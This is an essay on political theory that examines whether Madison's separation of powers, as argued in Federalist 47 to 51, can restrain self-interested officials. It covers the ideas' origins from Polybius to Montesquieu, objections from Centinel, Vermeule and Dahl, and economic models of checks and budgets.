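# Madison's separation of powers and whether ambition can counteract ambition

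## What separation of powers means and how the American version arose

Under the separation of powers, one body of government makes the laws, another carries them out and a third judges cases under them, with different people in each. James Madison, who helped to draft the United States Constitution of 1787 and later became the country's fourth president, thought this arrangement could keep rulers within their limits even if they were ambitious and not especially good, because each official would guard his own office against the others. Political thinkers have argued ever since over whether self-interested officials can restrain one another by rivalry alone. Recent writers have also borrowed Madison's design for groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, often alongside other agents.

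### The basic terms

A criminal case shows the separation of powers at work. The legislature passes the law, the executive's police and prosecutors bring the charge, and an independent court decides whether the accused broke the law. Levy (2020), in *The Separation of Powers and the Challenge to Constitutional Democracy*, treats this sequence as the minimum for calling a state constitutional. Regular courts elsewhere in the system do not make up for a president who can order the police to seize an opponent and answer to nobody for it.

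Dividing the powers also has a practical rationale. As Levin points out in *The Separation of Powers*, lawmaking in a large society requires compromise among many people, whereas carrying out the law often means reacting to events, which one person does better than a committee. Judges then review what the other two branches did.

Checks and balances are the powers that each body holds to block or correct the others. The standard example is the president's veto, which strictly speaking breaches the separation because it brings the president into lawmaking. *The Classic Concept*, a book chapter on the American design, therefore contrasts the Constitution with a "pure" system in which each branch keeps entirely to its own function. The breach is meant to prevent encroachment, which is one branch taking over another's powers.

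But checking alone does not amount to a separation of powers. Levy gives the example of Nazi Germany, where the SS, the Gestapo and the army competed for power and sometimes frustrated one another's plans. This competition brought the rule of law no closer, because it was not between those who made the law, those who enforced it and those who judged under it.

In a presidential system, such as that of the United States, voters choose the executive separately from the legislature and for a fixed term. In a parliamentary system, such as Canada's, the legislature can dismiss the executive, and the prime minister normally leads the legislature's largest party or coalition. Levy notes that parliaments dismiss the executive much more often than legislatures in presidential systems remove a president.

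Because the president is elected separately from the legislature, it also matters which party controls each. Government is unified when the president's party controls both chambers of the legislature, and divided when another party controls at least one. The United States had unified government in 2017 and 2018, when Republicans held the presidency, the House of Representatives and the Senate. It had divided government in 2019 and 2020, when Democrats controlled the House.

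### From mixed government to Montesquieu

The separation of powers grew out of an older idea, mixed government, in which a single ruler, an elite and the mass of citizens share power. Aristotle recommended a mixed constitution in the fourth century BC, though he worked out few of its institutions, and his version mostly combined rule by the wealthy few with rule by the many. He also listed lawmaking, execution and judging as functions of government, but Levin adds that he did not insist that different people perform them.

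The Greek historian Polybius gave a much fuller account in *The Histories* (second century BC), while trying to explain the rise of Rome. He thought that simple constitutions decay, with kingship turning into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy, and democracy into mob rule. In his view, Rome had held off this decay because its consuls, senate and people each had a share of power and needed the others.

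A Roman consul on campaign seemed to have the power of a king. He commanded the army and could spend public funds as he liked, but his legions got no grain, clothing or pay without the senate's consent. The senate also decided whether to replace him when his year ended, and he had to account to the people for his conduct when he left office. The senate controlled the treasury, but a single tribune, an officer bound to follow the people's wishes, could stop it from meeting. The people elected officials, passed laws and voted on war and peace. But they were careful with the senate because it could grant or refuse relief on public contracts, in which a great many citizens had money, and because senators judged the larger civil suits.

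Each part therefore feared interference from the others and restrained its ambitions. Polybius did not rely on virtue to produce this restraint. He says the mutual checks prove useful when prosperity makes Romans idle and insolent. Some of the checks seem to work in both directions, though. The senate had power over a citizen who kept quiet to protect his contract, and his silence did little to restrain it. Polybius also expected the Roman constitution to decline eventually, like every other constitution.

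Levy firmly distinguishes mixed government from separation of powers. In mixed government the classes share power and act together, as in the English formula of "the Crown in Parliament", under which monarch, Lords and Commons jointly hold supreme authority. The change came with Montesquieu (1748), a French nobleman who had spent a decade as a judge in Bordeaux. In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws*, he redescribed the English system as a division of functions.

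He starts from the premise that anyone who holds power tends to abuse it and push it as far as it will go, and he concludes that "power should be a check to power". He defines liberty as the peace of mind of a person who has no need to fear another. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws destroys that liberty, because he may make tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. A judge who is also the legislator has arbitrary control over life and liberty, and a judge who also holds executive power can behave as an oppressor. Levy connects this to the old legal principle that nobody may judge his own cause, because the executive is already a party to every criminal case as prosecutor.

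Montesquieu thought that the bodies holding government's separate powers needed different members with different interests, and ways of stopping one another. Venice had placed legislation, execution and judging in three different councils, but he thought it had gained little, because all three drew their members from the same nobility and so made up "almost one and the same power". In his account of England, the monarch can reject bills but cannot write them, and the chamber of nobles and the chamber of the people's representatives can each reject what the other passes. The legislature may examine how ministers have executed its laws, and the lower chamber may impeach ministers, but not the monarch, by charging them with abuses of office before the upper chamber.

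The courts have less power in this scheme than their later reputation suggests. Levy credits Montesquieu with raising the judicial power to equal standing with the others, and this is right about its independence. But Montesquieu wanted temporary panels of ordinary citizens for most trials, and he wrote that the judiciary was next to nothing as a power in need of balancing.

The motive for using the checks came from society. The populace resented the nobles' hereditary privileges, so the nobles had good reason to defend the chamber that protected those privileges. According to Levy, Montesquieu also counted on the nobles' pride in their rank to make them refuse a king's improper orders.

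### The state constitutions after 1776

The Americans who broke with Britain had read Montesquieu closely, but they had no king and no nobility, and they needed new governments at once. In *Power and Liberty*, Wood traces the American idea of separated powers to the state constitutions written between 1775 and the early 1780s, before the federal one. Virginia's 1776 constitution required the three departments to be separate and distinct, and barred anyone from exercising the powers of more than one of them at the same time.

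Jefferson described the results of the declaration in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1787). The two houses of the legislature chose the governor, his council, the judges of the superior courts, the attorney general and the treasurer. The governor's term lasted one year. Executive and judicial officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some also for keeping their posts, so they were unlikely to object if it took over their work. Objecting would have achieved little anyway, because the legislature could pass its decisions as acts, which bound the other branches.

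According to Jefferson, this was already happening. Legislators had decided disputes over rights that belonged in court, and they habitually directed the executive throughout the session. He thought they had done so inadvertently, without bad intentions, but that they or their successors would soon discover what the power was worth to them. The declaration had failed because "no barrier was provided between these several powers". It did not comfort him that voters had elected the legislature, since "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one".

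The two houses were also a weak check on each other, because the same electors chose both at the same time and tended to choose the same sort of men. Jefferson further argued that the body that wrote Virginia's constitution had only the authority of an ordinary legislature, so any later legislature could change it. In June 1781, with the war going badly, a proposal to give all power to a dictator failed in the house by only a few votes.

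Other states had similar trouble. In *Madison's Notes on the Constitutional Convention, July 17* (1787), Madison records telling the delegates in Philadelphia that the state executives were "little more than Cyphers" and the legislatures "omnipotent". Georgia's legislature appointed the judges every year. When Rhode Island's judges refused to execute a law they held unconstitutional, the legislature replaced them with more willing ones.

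Jefferson and Madison both had a stake in the complaint. Jefferson had been governor of Virginia from 1779 to 1781, and Madison was arguing that day for a national veto over state laws. But the appointment rules they described were public law that anyone could check, and the complaint was common. AEI's *The American Revolution and the Constitution* concludes that the founders' views of executives and courts mainly reflected their criticism of legislatures.

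Madison concluded from this experience that powers stay separate only if the people who hold them are independent of each other. An executive who depends on the legislature to keep his post will let it execute the laws as well as make them. Yet on that same 17 July the delegates rejected popular election of the executive by nine states to one, and agreed unanimously that the national legislature should choose him. They then voted to let him serve more than once, so he would have had to please the legislature to stay in office. This was close to Virginia's arrangement on a national scale, and the delegates gave it up only later in the summer.

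### What the 1787 Constitution lets each branch do to the others

Under the final text, reprinted in the Jack Miller Center's *The Constitutional Convention*, electors choose the president for four years, and federal judges keep their posts during good behaviour. Congress may not reduce a judge's salary, or change a president's during his term. These rules dealt with the dependence Jefferson had complained of. The barrier he had found missing took the form of powers that the branches hold over one another.

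| Power | Who holds it | Effect on the other branches |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | President | Stops a bill that Congress has passed |
| Override | Congress | Makes a vetoed bill law by a two-thirds vote in each chamber |
| Consent to appointments | Senate | Judges and senior officials whom the president nominates need a majority |
| Consent to treaties | Senate | A treaty that the president negotiates needs a two-thirds vote |
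| The purse | Congress | The executive can spend only what Congress has appropriated by law |
| Impeachment | House and Senate | The House charges a president, official or judge; the Senate can convict and remove by a two-thirds vote |
| Shape of the courts | Congress | Decides which federal courts exist below the Supreme Court |
| Judicial review | Courts | Judges set aside laws and executive acts that conflict with the Constitution |

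The Constitution expressly grants the other checks but not judicial review. The courts asserted it later, and the Supreme Court first struck down part of an act of Congress in 1803.

Most of the other entries are powers to refuse. The Senate can reject a nominee but not nominate one, and the president can veto a bill but not pass one. Levin attributes this to the need to keep the mixing marginal, which meant giving each branch modest means of defence but no real share in the others' work. Montesquieu had already drawn the same distinction between a power of rejecting and a power of resolving. The Americans departed from him on impeachment. He let the legislature punish ministers but not the monarch, whereas Congress can remove the president.

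These powers restrain others only if their holders are willing to use them. Montesquieu's nobles and the senators of Polybius's Rome had a rank of their own to defend. American presidents, legislators and judges had no such separate standing, since they all drew their authority, directly or indirectly, from the same people. In Levy's account, the framers had to hope that officials would be attached enough to their offices to resist.

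## Madison's case: officials who defend their own offices restrain one another

Madison addressed the question of motive in *The Federalist*, the newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. Numbers 47 to 51 form a single argument. Madison rules out simpler ways of keeping the branches apart in the first four, then turns to rivalry between officials in No. 51, published on 6 February 1788. Hamilton also claimed to have written No. 51, but the internal evidence points to Madison.

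### The argument of Federalist 47 to 51

1. Some mixing of powers is necessary. Critics complained that the Constitution broke Montesquieu's rule, since the president could veto laws and the Senate had a say in appointments. Madison agrees in No. 47 that it is tyranny for the same hands to hold all three powers. But he reads Montesquieu as objecting only when whoever holds the whole of one power also exercises the whole of another. England, Montesquieu's own model, had a king who could reject bills and a House of Lords that served as the highest court of appeal. Massachusetts had declared a strict separation in its constitution and then given its governor a veto.

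2. Written boundaries do not hold. No. 48 relies on Jefferson's account of Virginia and on the findings of Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, an elected body that met in 1783 and 1784 to review whether the state had kept to its constitution. The council found that the legislature had altered judges' salaries and decided cases that belonged in court. Madison grants that the war explained some of this. He expects legislatures to be the usual offenders, because their powers are broad and hard to define and because they control the money, including other officials' pay.

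3. Appeals to the people are no remedy. Jefferson had proposed that any two branches could call a convention to correct a breach, by a two-thirds vote in each. Madison objects in No. 49 that two branches might combine against the third, and that frequent appeals would stir up public passions and wear away the respect a government gains with age. Legislators are also numerous and well known locally, so they would win many of the convention's seats and judge their own conduct. Reviews at fixed intervals, the subject of No. 50, do no better. If they come soon, the reviewers are still caught up in the quarrel, and if they come late, the prospect of censure is too distant to deter anyone. Leading members of Pennsylvania's council had served in the government they were reviewing, and they split into the same two parties on every important question.

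4. Each branch needs a will of its own. Madison, in *The Federalist 51*, wants the members of each branch to have as little part as possible in choosing the members of the others, and not to depend on them for pay. Applied strictly, this would mean that the people chose all three branches through separate channels. He makes an exception for judges, who need special qualifications and whose permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

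5. Officials need the means to resist and a personal motive to do so. The means are powers such as the veto. The motive comes from tying the official's own interest to "the constitutional rights of the place". A president who lets Congress take over his appointments loses influence that he personally enjoys, so he has a selfish reason to stop it.

The fifth step has to address the fact that the veto is itself only a written provision. If written limits could not restrain Virginia's legislature, adding another will not help unless somebody gains by acting on it. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule reads the essays as calling for checks that are, in economic terms, incentive-compatible, which means that the people who are supposed to use them are better off doing so.

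### The strong legislature and the second layer of security

Madison thinks the legislature is necessarily the strongest branch in a republic, so he would weaken it by dividing it into two chambers that are elected differently and connected as little as possible. Under the 1787 Constitution, voters elected the House every two years, while state legislatures chose senators for six-year terms.

Madison would also strengthen the executive, though he has doubts about an absolute veto. A president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Madison instead suggests linking the executive to the weaker chamber, evidently the Senate, so that the chamber will support the executive's rights without abandoning the legislature's. The Constitution creates roughly this kind of link. A president can sustain a veto with the support of just over a third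 of the senators, and because senators share in appointments and treaties, they have some reason to protect those powers from the House.

Federalism adds what Madison calls "a double security". The people divide the power they give up between the federal government and the states, and each government then divides its portion among separate branches. If the federal branches fail to restrain one another, the states can still resist them.

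Madison also warns that a majority can oppress a minority even if every branch stays within its limits. He expects the variety of interests and religious sects in a large republic to make such a majority unlikely to form. The political scientist Robert Dahl later argued that this kind of social diversity restrains rulers more than constitutions do.

### What has to be true for rivalry to work

The argument depends on three assumptions about officials. One is that their interests are tied to their office. A senator has to care enough about the Senate's powers to quarrel with a president who could help his career. Party loyalty often gives him a reason to avoid that quarrel.

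Madison also says that officials' powers to defend their offices should be "commensurate to the danger" of attack. An official who is eager to resist can do little without the means. Hamilton admitted in No. 78, for example, that courts control neither the army nor the treasury.

The third assumption is that officials gain more by resisting a rival branch than by bargaining with it, and Madison says the least about this one. He argued against Jefferson's convention plan by warning that two branches could combine against the third, yet No. 51 does not explain why the same two branches would not combine under his own plan. A legislature might let a president take over an unpopular decision in return for spending in its members' districts. Both sides would then serve their own ambitions without anyone defending the boundary between their powers.

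Some later work suggests that such bargains are unlikely to go very far. Magill, in *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law*, argues that the branches are not single actors with cohesive interests. They contain many officials and sub-units with different constituencies and ways of working, and she sees little chance that so varied a group would collude to concentrate power in a few hands. This supports the third assumption but weakens the first, because if officials' incentives do not follow their branch, fewer of them have a selfish reason to defend it.

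### Whether the mechanism works without virtue

Law & Liberty's *The Rational Federalist* treats self-interest as a worst-case test. Madison supposes that officials are ambitious and narrowly selfish for the same reason that an engineer tests a bridge with more than its ordinary load. This is a better reading than the common one, that he designed a government for people with no virtue at all. He had written in No. 10 that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm", which implies that they sometimes will be.

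His other writings from 1788 support this. No. 55 addresses the fear that a House of only 65 members would be easy to corrupt. Madison replies that people are bad enough to call for some distrust and good enough to deserve some confidence, and that republics rely on the good qualities more than other governments do. In No. 57 he says that a constitution should first find rulers with the wisdom and virtue to pursue the common good, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous in office. He lists gratitude and duty, alongside interest and ambition, among the ties that bind representatives to voters.

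At Virginia's ratifying convention on 20 June 1788, Madison told the delegates that no form of government could secure liberty if the people had no virtue. He was counting on voters to have enough virtue and intelligence to choose good representatives, so that the country would not have to depend on trust in its rulers.

These statements are consistent with No. 51 if the two concern different people. Officials can guard the boundary between branches out of self-interest, but voters need some judgement and public spirit. Madison writes in No. 51 that dependence on the people is "the primary control" on government and that the internal checks are "auxiliary precautions". The two controls are connected because ambitious politicians want to win elections. If voters reward a president for taking over the legislature's powers, a legislator who wants to keep his seat may do better by helping the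 president.

A modest amount of virtue among officials can even do harm. Vermeule (2010), in *The Invisible Hand in Legal and Political Theory*, imagines a president who always tries to enlarge presidential power, facing a Congress and a Supreme Court that judge each dispute on its merits. They give way when the public interest favours the president, but he never gives way to them, so power shifts towards him even though the other two institutions are acting in good faith. Selfish rivals might have restrained him better. Vermeule claims only that this can happen. The shift would be welcome if the presidency had been too weak to begin with, and a public-spirited court might balance a selfish president against an equally selfish Congress.

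### Centinel's objection

The obvious objection to this scheme appeared in print four months before No. 51. Samuel Bryan, a Pennsylvania politician who wrote as "Centinel", was an Anti-Federalist, an opponent of the new Constitution. In *Centinel 1*, he criticized John Adams, later the second president, for wanting three balancing powers in government. Bryan doubted that anyone could build such a government. It would need three orders with equal weight in society and interests so distinct that no two would join to destroy the third. He said that Adams, for all his research, had found no government that worked this way. If one did exist, Bryan argued, it would not last a day, because people differ so much in talent and industry that one body would soon gain the upper hand and use each gain to win the next. Even in England, which had a hereditary nobility with interests of its own, he thought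 public opinion was the only effective check on the government.

He then asks what good the balance would do even if it could be built. If every official pursues private interest and ambition, how could the happiness of the community result from "such jarring adverse interests"?

Bryan preferred a simple government like Pennsylvania's, with a single legislative chamber, short terms and compulsory rotation out of office. He thought a republic needed a virtuous people and fairly equal property. He also thought it needed clear responsibility, because most people follow public affairs only loosely. Voters know whom to dismiss when there is one chamber, but when several bodies share power, some will blame the Senate for an abuse and others the House, and the guilty may escape.

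Madison's best defense is that he claimed less than Bryan supposed. Rivalry between branches is meant to stop one of them from gathering all the powers, and it can do that without making the community happy or its laws wise. Bryan's alternative, a single chamber with frequent elections, also had a poor record. Pennsylvania already had both, and Madison took some of his main examples of legislative encroachment from that state. Bryan had been a clerk on the Council of Censors that reported them. The council was bitterly partisan, as Madison complained, so its findings are not neutral evidence. Still, clear responsibility had not kept the legislature within its limits, perhaps because voters do not always mind when a body they elected exceeds its powers.

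His point about blame is harder to answer. Divided power does make it more difficult for voters to tell who did what, and Madison's primary control on government depends on their knowing this.

### Vermeule's version

Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Criticism of Checks and Balances* compares the idea Bryan attacked to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people who pursue their own gain in a market also serve the general welfare. Vermeule says an argument of this kind must show that self-interested actions settle into a stable pattern, name a benefit the pattern produces, and supply a mechanism that connects the two. In a competitive market, prices are the mechanism. A baker who wastes flour pays for it, so his private costs roughly match the cost to society.

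Vermeule finds nothing comparable between branches of government. A legislature that blocks a needed law does not bear the resulting harm. In theory the branches could bargain for a better result, but he sees two obstacles. Each branch consists of people with their own agendas, so a deal that suits the negotiators may not suit the branch, let alone the voters. And no outside authority can enforce the deal. Long-term partners sometimes keep their word to protect their reputations, but officials come and go. He even doubts that the results follow a stable pattern, since they may simply depend on political accidents.

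Madison's defenders can say that rivalry protects liberty by making laws harder to pass. Vermeule replies that the same obstacles also stop laws that would protect people from an oppressive state government or from private abuse. There is no general reason to expect a net gain in liberty.

This is a strong answer to anyone who values separated powers mainly because they slow legislation down. It is weaker against the older argument about who may do what. A person arrested by the executive needs an independent court however many laws the legislature passes. In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, Waldron defends separation and treats the scepticism of Vermeule and his co-author Eric Posner as a reason to state its purpose more exactly. But Madison still needs a mechanism to keep the branches separate, because a good reason for separating them does not show that ambition will keep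 them that way.

### A model in which rivalry helps voters

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, agree with Madison that elections are the main way to discipline officials but are not enough. They compare a constitution to an incomplete contract because it leaves officials room to abuse their power. They argue that separating the executive from the legislature helps voters only if appropriate checks create a conflict of interest between the two bodies and also require both to agree on policy.

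A simplified example with hypothetical numbers shows why the requirement to agree matters. Suppose a country can raise at most 100 a year in taxes, and voters want public services costing 30. Any money officials take for themselves is raised in addition to that 30. Voters can dismiss officials who take too much, but only after the money is gone. Officials value each year half as much as the year before.

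A single ruler who controls the whole budget can seize all 100 at once and lose office. Voters can prevent this only by making office worth at least as much to him. They therefore have to let him take 50 a year, which is worth 100 to him now (50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on). With another 30 spent on services, taxes are 80.

If a president and a legislature can each draw on the budget alone, either can seize whatever the other has not drawn. If each takes an amount *t* every year, staying in office is worth 2*t* and seizing the rest is worth 100 − *t*. The two are equal when *t* is about 33, so voters have to tolerate total takings of about 67. Separation has made things worse because there are now two officials to satisfy and neither can stop the other from emptying the treasury. In a related paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini call this danger a "common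 pool" problem.

Suppose instead that the president sets the total, the legislature decides how to split it, and no money is paid out unless both agree. The president now has no reason to want a larger budget, because the legislature would keep all but a token amount of the extra and voters would dismiss him for the higher taxes. He therefore holds the total down to what voters will accept. The legislature can still seize what is in the budget, but the budget is smaller. With a total of 60, voters have to let it take 30 a year, since 30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on adds up to the 60 it could seize at once. The other 30 pays for services.

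| Arrangement | Taxes | Services | Officials' takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Two branches, each drawing alone | 97 | 30 | 67 |
| Two branches, both consenting: one sets the total, the other the split | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| The same two branches in collusion | 80 | 30 | 50 |

(The third row leaves out the president's token.)

The two officials in the third row are no more honest than the single ruler, but takings fall because the official who would get the extra money is not the one who could enlarge the budget. The lower taxes are consistent with a related model in *Towards Micropolitical Foundations of Public Finance* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997), where separation of powers leads to smaller government and less waste than a simple legislature does.

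Collusion removes this restraint. If the president agrees to raise the total and the legislature agrees to share the proceeds, they can seize 100, as a single ruler could, and voters must again tolerate takings of 50. Both officials would like the deal, since sharing 50 a year can leave each better off than when one gets 30 and the other a token amount.

The president and the legislature may find it hard to trust each other, however, because the president has to raise the total first and then rely on the legislature to pay him. Vermeule observed that nobody can enforce bargains between branches, and he counted this against Madison. But when a bargain is at the voters' expense, the lack of enforcement helps protect them. It protects them less when the same officials expect to deal with each other for many years, because each can punish a broken promise the following year.

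Vermeule knew of the model, and he notes that results like this one must assume limits on bargaining or collusion. He contrasts it with a model by Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin in which separated branches harm one another and, even if they bargain, never do better than a unitary government. The two models reach different conclusions largely because they involve different kinds of bargain. Brennan and Hamlin's branches bargain to repair damage they have done to each other, while the pair in the budget example bargain to rob the public. Neither model measures how often each kind of bargain occurs in real governments.

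Persson and colleagues also partly answer Bryan's worry about blame. In their account, the right checks help voters get information from officials. A president who would lose his post over the legislature's spending has good reason to tell voters about it.

Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) argue in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* that limiting how much politicians take for themselves can make them easier to bribe. In their basic model, the president sets taxes, payments to citizens and the total that politicians take, while the legislature can change only how politicians divide that total. The president has no reason to collect money for the legislature, so politicians take nothing, a result the economists call extreme. But a president who gets nothing from office is cheap to bribe. Where a rich elite is well organised, it can pay him to drop policies that help the poor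 majority. Poor voters may then prefer an unchecked president who steals from them but is too expensive for the elite to bribe.

Acemoglu and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why 72% of voters in Venezuela's December 1999 referendum approved a constitution that moved powers from the legislature to President Hugo Chávez. They find a fair amount of evidence that he and the presidents of Ecuador and Bolivia wanted to break an oligarchy's hold on politics. They admit that none of the three explicitly said in his speeches that checks had made presidents cheaper to buy.

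## Dahl's case: society restrains rulers more than constitutions do

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, published *A Preface to Democratic Theory* in 1956. He thought Madison and his admirers had credited the Constitution with restraints on rulers that came from American society. In the expanded edition, Dahl (2013) rewrites Madison's case as numbered hypotheses and definitions, so that readers can see which parts rest on evidence and which depend only on the choice of words.

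Dahl admits that this is a little unfair to Madison, who was "up to his ears in politics" and writing to win an argument. Madison left many assumptions unstated, so Dahl had to supply them. He says he tried to make the position as coherent as possible and not to weaken it.

### The argument Dahl finds in Madison

The first hypothesis is that any individual or group will tyrannize over others unless external checks restrain them. An external check is a reward or penalty, or the expectation of one, that comes from someone other than the person it restrains. Tyranny is "every severe deprivation of a natural right". It follows that a majority and a minority will each tyrannize over the other if unchecked.

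The second hypothesis, which concerns the separation of powers, is that external checks disappear when the same people hold all legislative, executive and judicial power. If both hypotheses are true, accumulating these powers leads to tyranny. Madison went further in No. 47 and called the accumulation of powers the very definition of tyranny. Dahl sets that wording aside as trivial. If tyranny just means accumulated powers, separating them prevents tyranny by definition, which doesn't show whether separation protects anyone.

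Madison's goal, as Dahl reconstructs it, is a republic without tyranny. This requires at least that nobody hold all three powers and that no faction succeed in acting against the rights of other citizens or the community's lasting interests. In No. 10, Madison had defined a faction as a majority or minority whose shared passion or interest sets it against those rights and interests. Dahl's remaining hypotheses are that frequent elections alone are not a strong enough check, that a majority can vote down a minority faction, and that a large and varied electorate makes a majority faction less likely to form.

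Dahl finds that Madison's circle supported the first hypothesis with examples from Greek and Roman history and with a set of psychological axioms. The axioms hold that people pursue their desires until they have had enough, and that they desire power. Neither the examples nor the axioms can establish a claim about every individual and every group, and Dahl's objections begin with this problem.

### Whether "tyranny" has a workable meaning

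To use the definition of tyranny, someone has to know which rights are natural and which deprivations are severe. Dahl finds no satisfactory answer in Madison or his contemporaries, who agreed about natural rights only in the abstract. It is also unclear who should decide. If each person judges for himself, he can call any tax he resents tyranny, and any government can be called tyrannical. If the majority judges, it can always decide that its own acts are not tyranny. A wiser few could decide, but Dahl thinks this would bring Madison close to antidemocratic theorists such as Plato and Lenin. The definition of faction has the same problem, because it also depends on rights and on interests that nobody has listed.

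In *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's "Preface"*, the philosopher Douglas Morgan (1957) calls this case "more peripheral than profound" and adds that a Madisonian who sees wanton torture will not change his mind about it because of a vote count. This is fair, since people can recognise clear cases of tyranny without agreeing on the borderline ones. But the political disputes that matter most, such as those over property or taxation, are usually borderline, and Madison gives no way to tell in those cases whether a majority is oppressive or has merely won the vote.

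The political scientist George Carey, in *Separation of Powers and the Madisonian Model* (1978), replies that Dahl created the difficulty by merging two problems. In No. 10, Madison worries about one part of society oppressing another, and he relies on social variety to guard against majority faction. In Nos. 47 to 51 he worries mainly about officials who use their powers arbitrarily against everyone else, which Carey calls governmental tyranny, and he relies on rival branches to restrain them. Carey argues that Dahl's definition of tyranny suits the first problem, but that Dahl uses it to judge the separation of powers, which is a remedy for the second.

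The text of No. 51 supports Carey. After discussing the branches, Madison says that a republic must *also* guard one part of society against the injustice of the other. This distinction gives meaning to much of what Dahl had called meaningless, because encroachment is easier to identify than a violation of natural rights. For example, anyone could see that Virginia's legislature was deciding cases that belonged in court.

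Carey's defence of Madison only partly succeeds. Carey grants that a ruler might hold all the powers and not abuse them, and he imagines Madison answering that such rulers are rare. If so, the link between accumulated powers and tyranny is a generalisation from experience, as Dahl said, and needs evidence. The two remedies also overlap more than Carey suggests. Madison wrote in No. 63 that the Senate might sometimes have to protect the people from "their own temporary errors", and that this precaution was still needed in a large territory. Carey treats the extra protection as a side benefit of a chamber that Madison wanted for other reasons.

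### Restraints inside officials and around them

Dahl also thinks the first hypothesis is wrong about people. Conscience and upbringing keep many of them from abusing others even when they could get away with it, and some societies instil these restraints better than others. External checks need not come from another branch of government or be provided by a constitution. A minister who expects to lose the respect of colleagues and friends also faces a penalty.

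Madison told the Philadelphia convention on 6 June 1787 that conscience was inadequate in individuals and that little could be expected from it in large groups. Still, Dahl is right about the wording, because a hypothesis about what *any* unchecked person or group will do is false if even one of them behaves decently. The flaw does less damage to Madison's design, since a constitution-maker needs to assume only that some officials will abuse their power and that nobody can reliably identify them in advance.

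Oddly, the best support for Dahl on this point comes from Carey. He infers that Madison must have assumed that members of the different branches would broadly agree on the limits of each branch's powers, and would hold back enough not to keep pushing the system to the edge of collapse. A president could lawfully veto every bill, and Congress could lawfully refuse to pay for the president's staff. If the system works only because officials refrain from such things, the checks depend on habits that the Constitution cannot create.

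### Whether separate branches are necessary or sufficient

Dahl uses parliamentary democracies as a counterexample to the claim that tyranny follows when powers are not separate. In Britain, the leaders of the majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws they want and carry them out. Madison's reasoning implies that Britain should therefore be a tyranny, but few people would call it one.

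This objection succeeds against part of the American design, since a country can evidently do without a separately elected executive who can veto bills. Madison's defenders cannot reply that only the union of all three powers is dangerous, because in No. 47 he quotes with approval Montesquieu's warning that there can be no liberty when the same person or body holds the legislative and executive powers. But British judges have had secure tenure since the early eighteenth century, so the British case does not show that a country can do without independent courts. Dahl gave courts little credit, arguing in a 1957 study that the Supreme Court seldom holds out for long against a persistent majority in Congress. Von der Muhll (1977), in *Robert A. Dahl and the Study of Contemporary Democracy*, observes that Dahl tended to discount control that works by appeal to standards people have already accepted,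 as much judicial decision-making does.

Dahl also denies that separate branches are sufficient. The American South illustrates this, though the example is not Dahl's. From the 1890s until the 1960s, Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting, and every one of those states had a separate governor, legislature and judiciary. The branches did not oppose one another over this because they all depended on the same white electorate.

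Madison never claimed that the separation of powers was enough on its own, however. Dahl's fifth hypothesis lists it as one of at least two necessary conditions. The objection therefore counts against the popular belief that Americans are free because their Constitution divides power, but not against Madison.

### Which minorities the design protects

A rule that lets a minority block a majority helps whichever minority can use it. Dahl suspects that Madison had in mind a minority whose "advantages of status, power, and wealth" an unrestrained majority would not tolerate for ever.

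In a later chapter, Dahl considers a better justification for minority vetoes. Suppose 60% of citizens mildly favour a law and the other 40% passionately oppose it. One might want the 40% to win, but no voting rule can identify the people who care most. Equal representation of the states in the Senate, for example, gives extra weight to people in small states, whatever the issue and however strongly they feel. Dahl concludes that constitutional and procedural rules cannot solve the problem of intensity.

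The Missouri dispute of 1819 illustrates the danger. The House voted to admit Missouri as a state only if it brought in no more slaves, and the Senate removed the condition. This protected slaveholders, a privileged minority. The people they enslaved were in far greater danger and had no vote in either chamber.

Carey defends Madison's motives, with some success. Madison opposed equal votes for the states at the convention and accepted them only as the lesser evil. He told the delegates that the important division was between states with and without slaves, and had little to do with their size. Carey argues that the Senate was meant to delay majorities, and that a persistent majority would eventually get its way. He therefore calls Madison's departures from political equality trivial.

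That word is hard to accept because, as Dahl (2005) points out in *James Madison*, Madison actively supported the clause that gave slave states additional representatives for three-fifths of their slaves. The effects of a veto also do not depend on why its designer wanted it, so the objection still holds as a claim about what the design does, even if Dahl misjudged Madison's intentions.

### Polyarchy and its social conditions

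Dahl does not conclude that majorities should simply rule. He describes a perfectly democratic organisation by eight conditions:

1. Every member votes.
2. All votes have equal weight.
3. The option with the most votes wins.
4. Any member who prefers another option can put it on the ballot.
5. All members have the same information about the options.
6. The winning leaders or policies displace the losers.
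7. Officials carry out the orders of those who were elected.
8. Decisions between elections follow the same rules, or stay subordinate to the election result.

No real country meets these conditions fully, and Dahl doubts that any could. He therefore treats each as a scale and uses "polyarchy" for a system that reaches a reasonable minimum on all of them. In *Polyarchy*, Dahl (1972) gives a more practical list of guarantees, including the right to vote, freedom of expression, freedom to form organisations, alternative sources of information, and free and fair elections.

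Neither list mentions separate branches. Competitive elections restrain leaders in a polyarchy because winning requires the support of many different groups. A party that depends on farmers, trade unionists and several churches takes a risk if it persecutes any one of them. That group's members may switch to the opposition, and the other groups may fear that they will be next. Krouse (1982) explains in *Polyarchy & Participation* that Dahl calls the result "minorities rule". Dahl contrasts it with dictatorship, in which a single minority rules, and with rule by a united majority, which he thinks rarely exists.

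In *Polyarchy* Dahl also argues that a government is more likely to tolerate its opponents when suppressing them would hurt it more than tolerating them. Suppression is harder and riskier in a society where many groups have their own money and organisations and no single group controls the means of violence. These conditions give selfish rulers, as well as decent ones, a reason to tolerate opposition.

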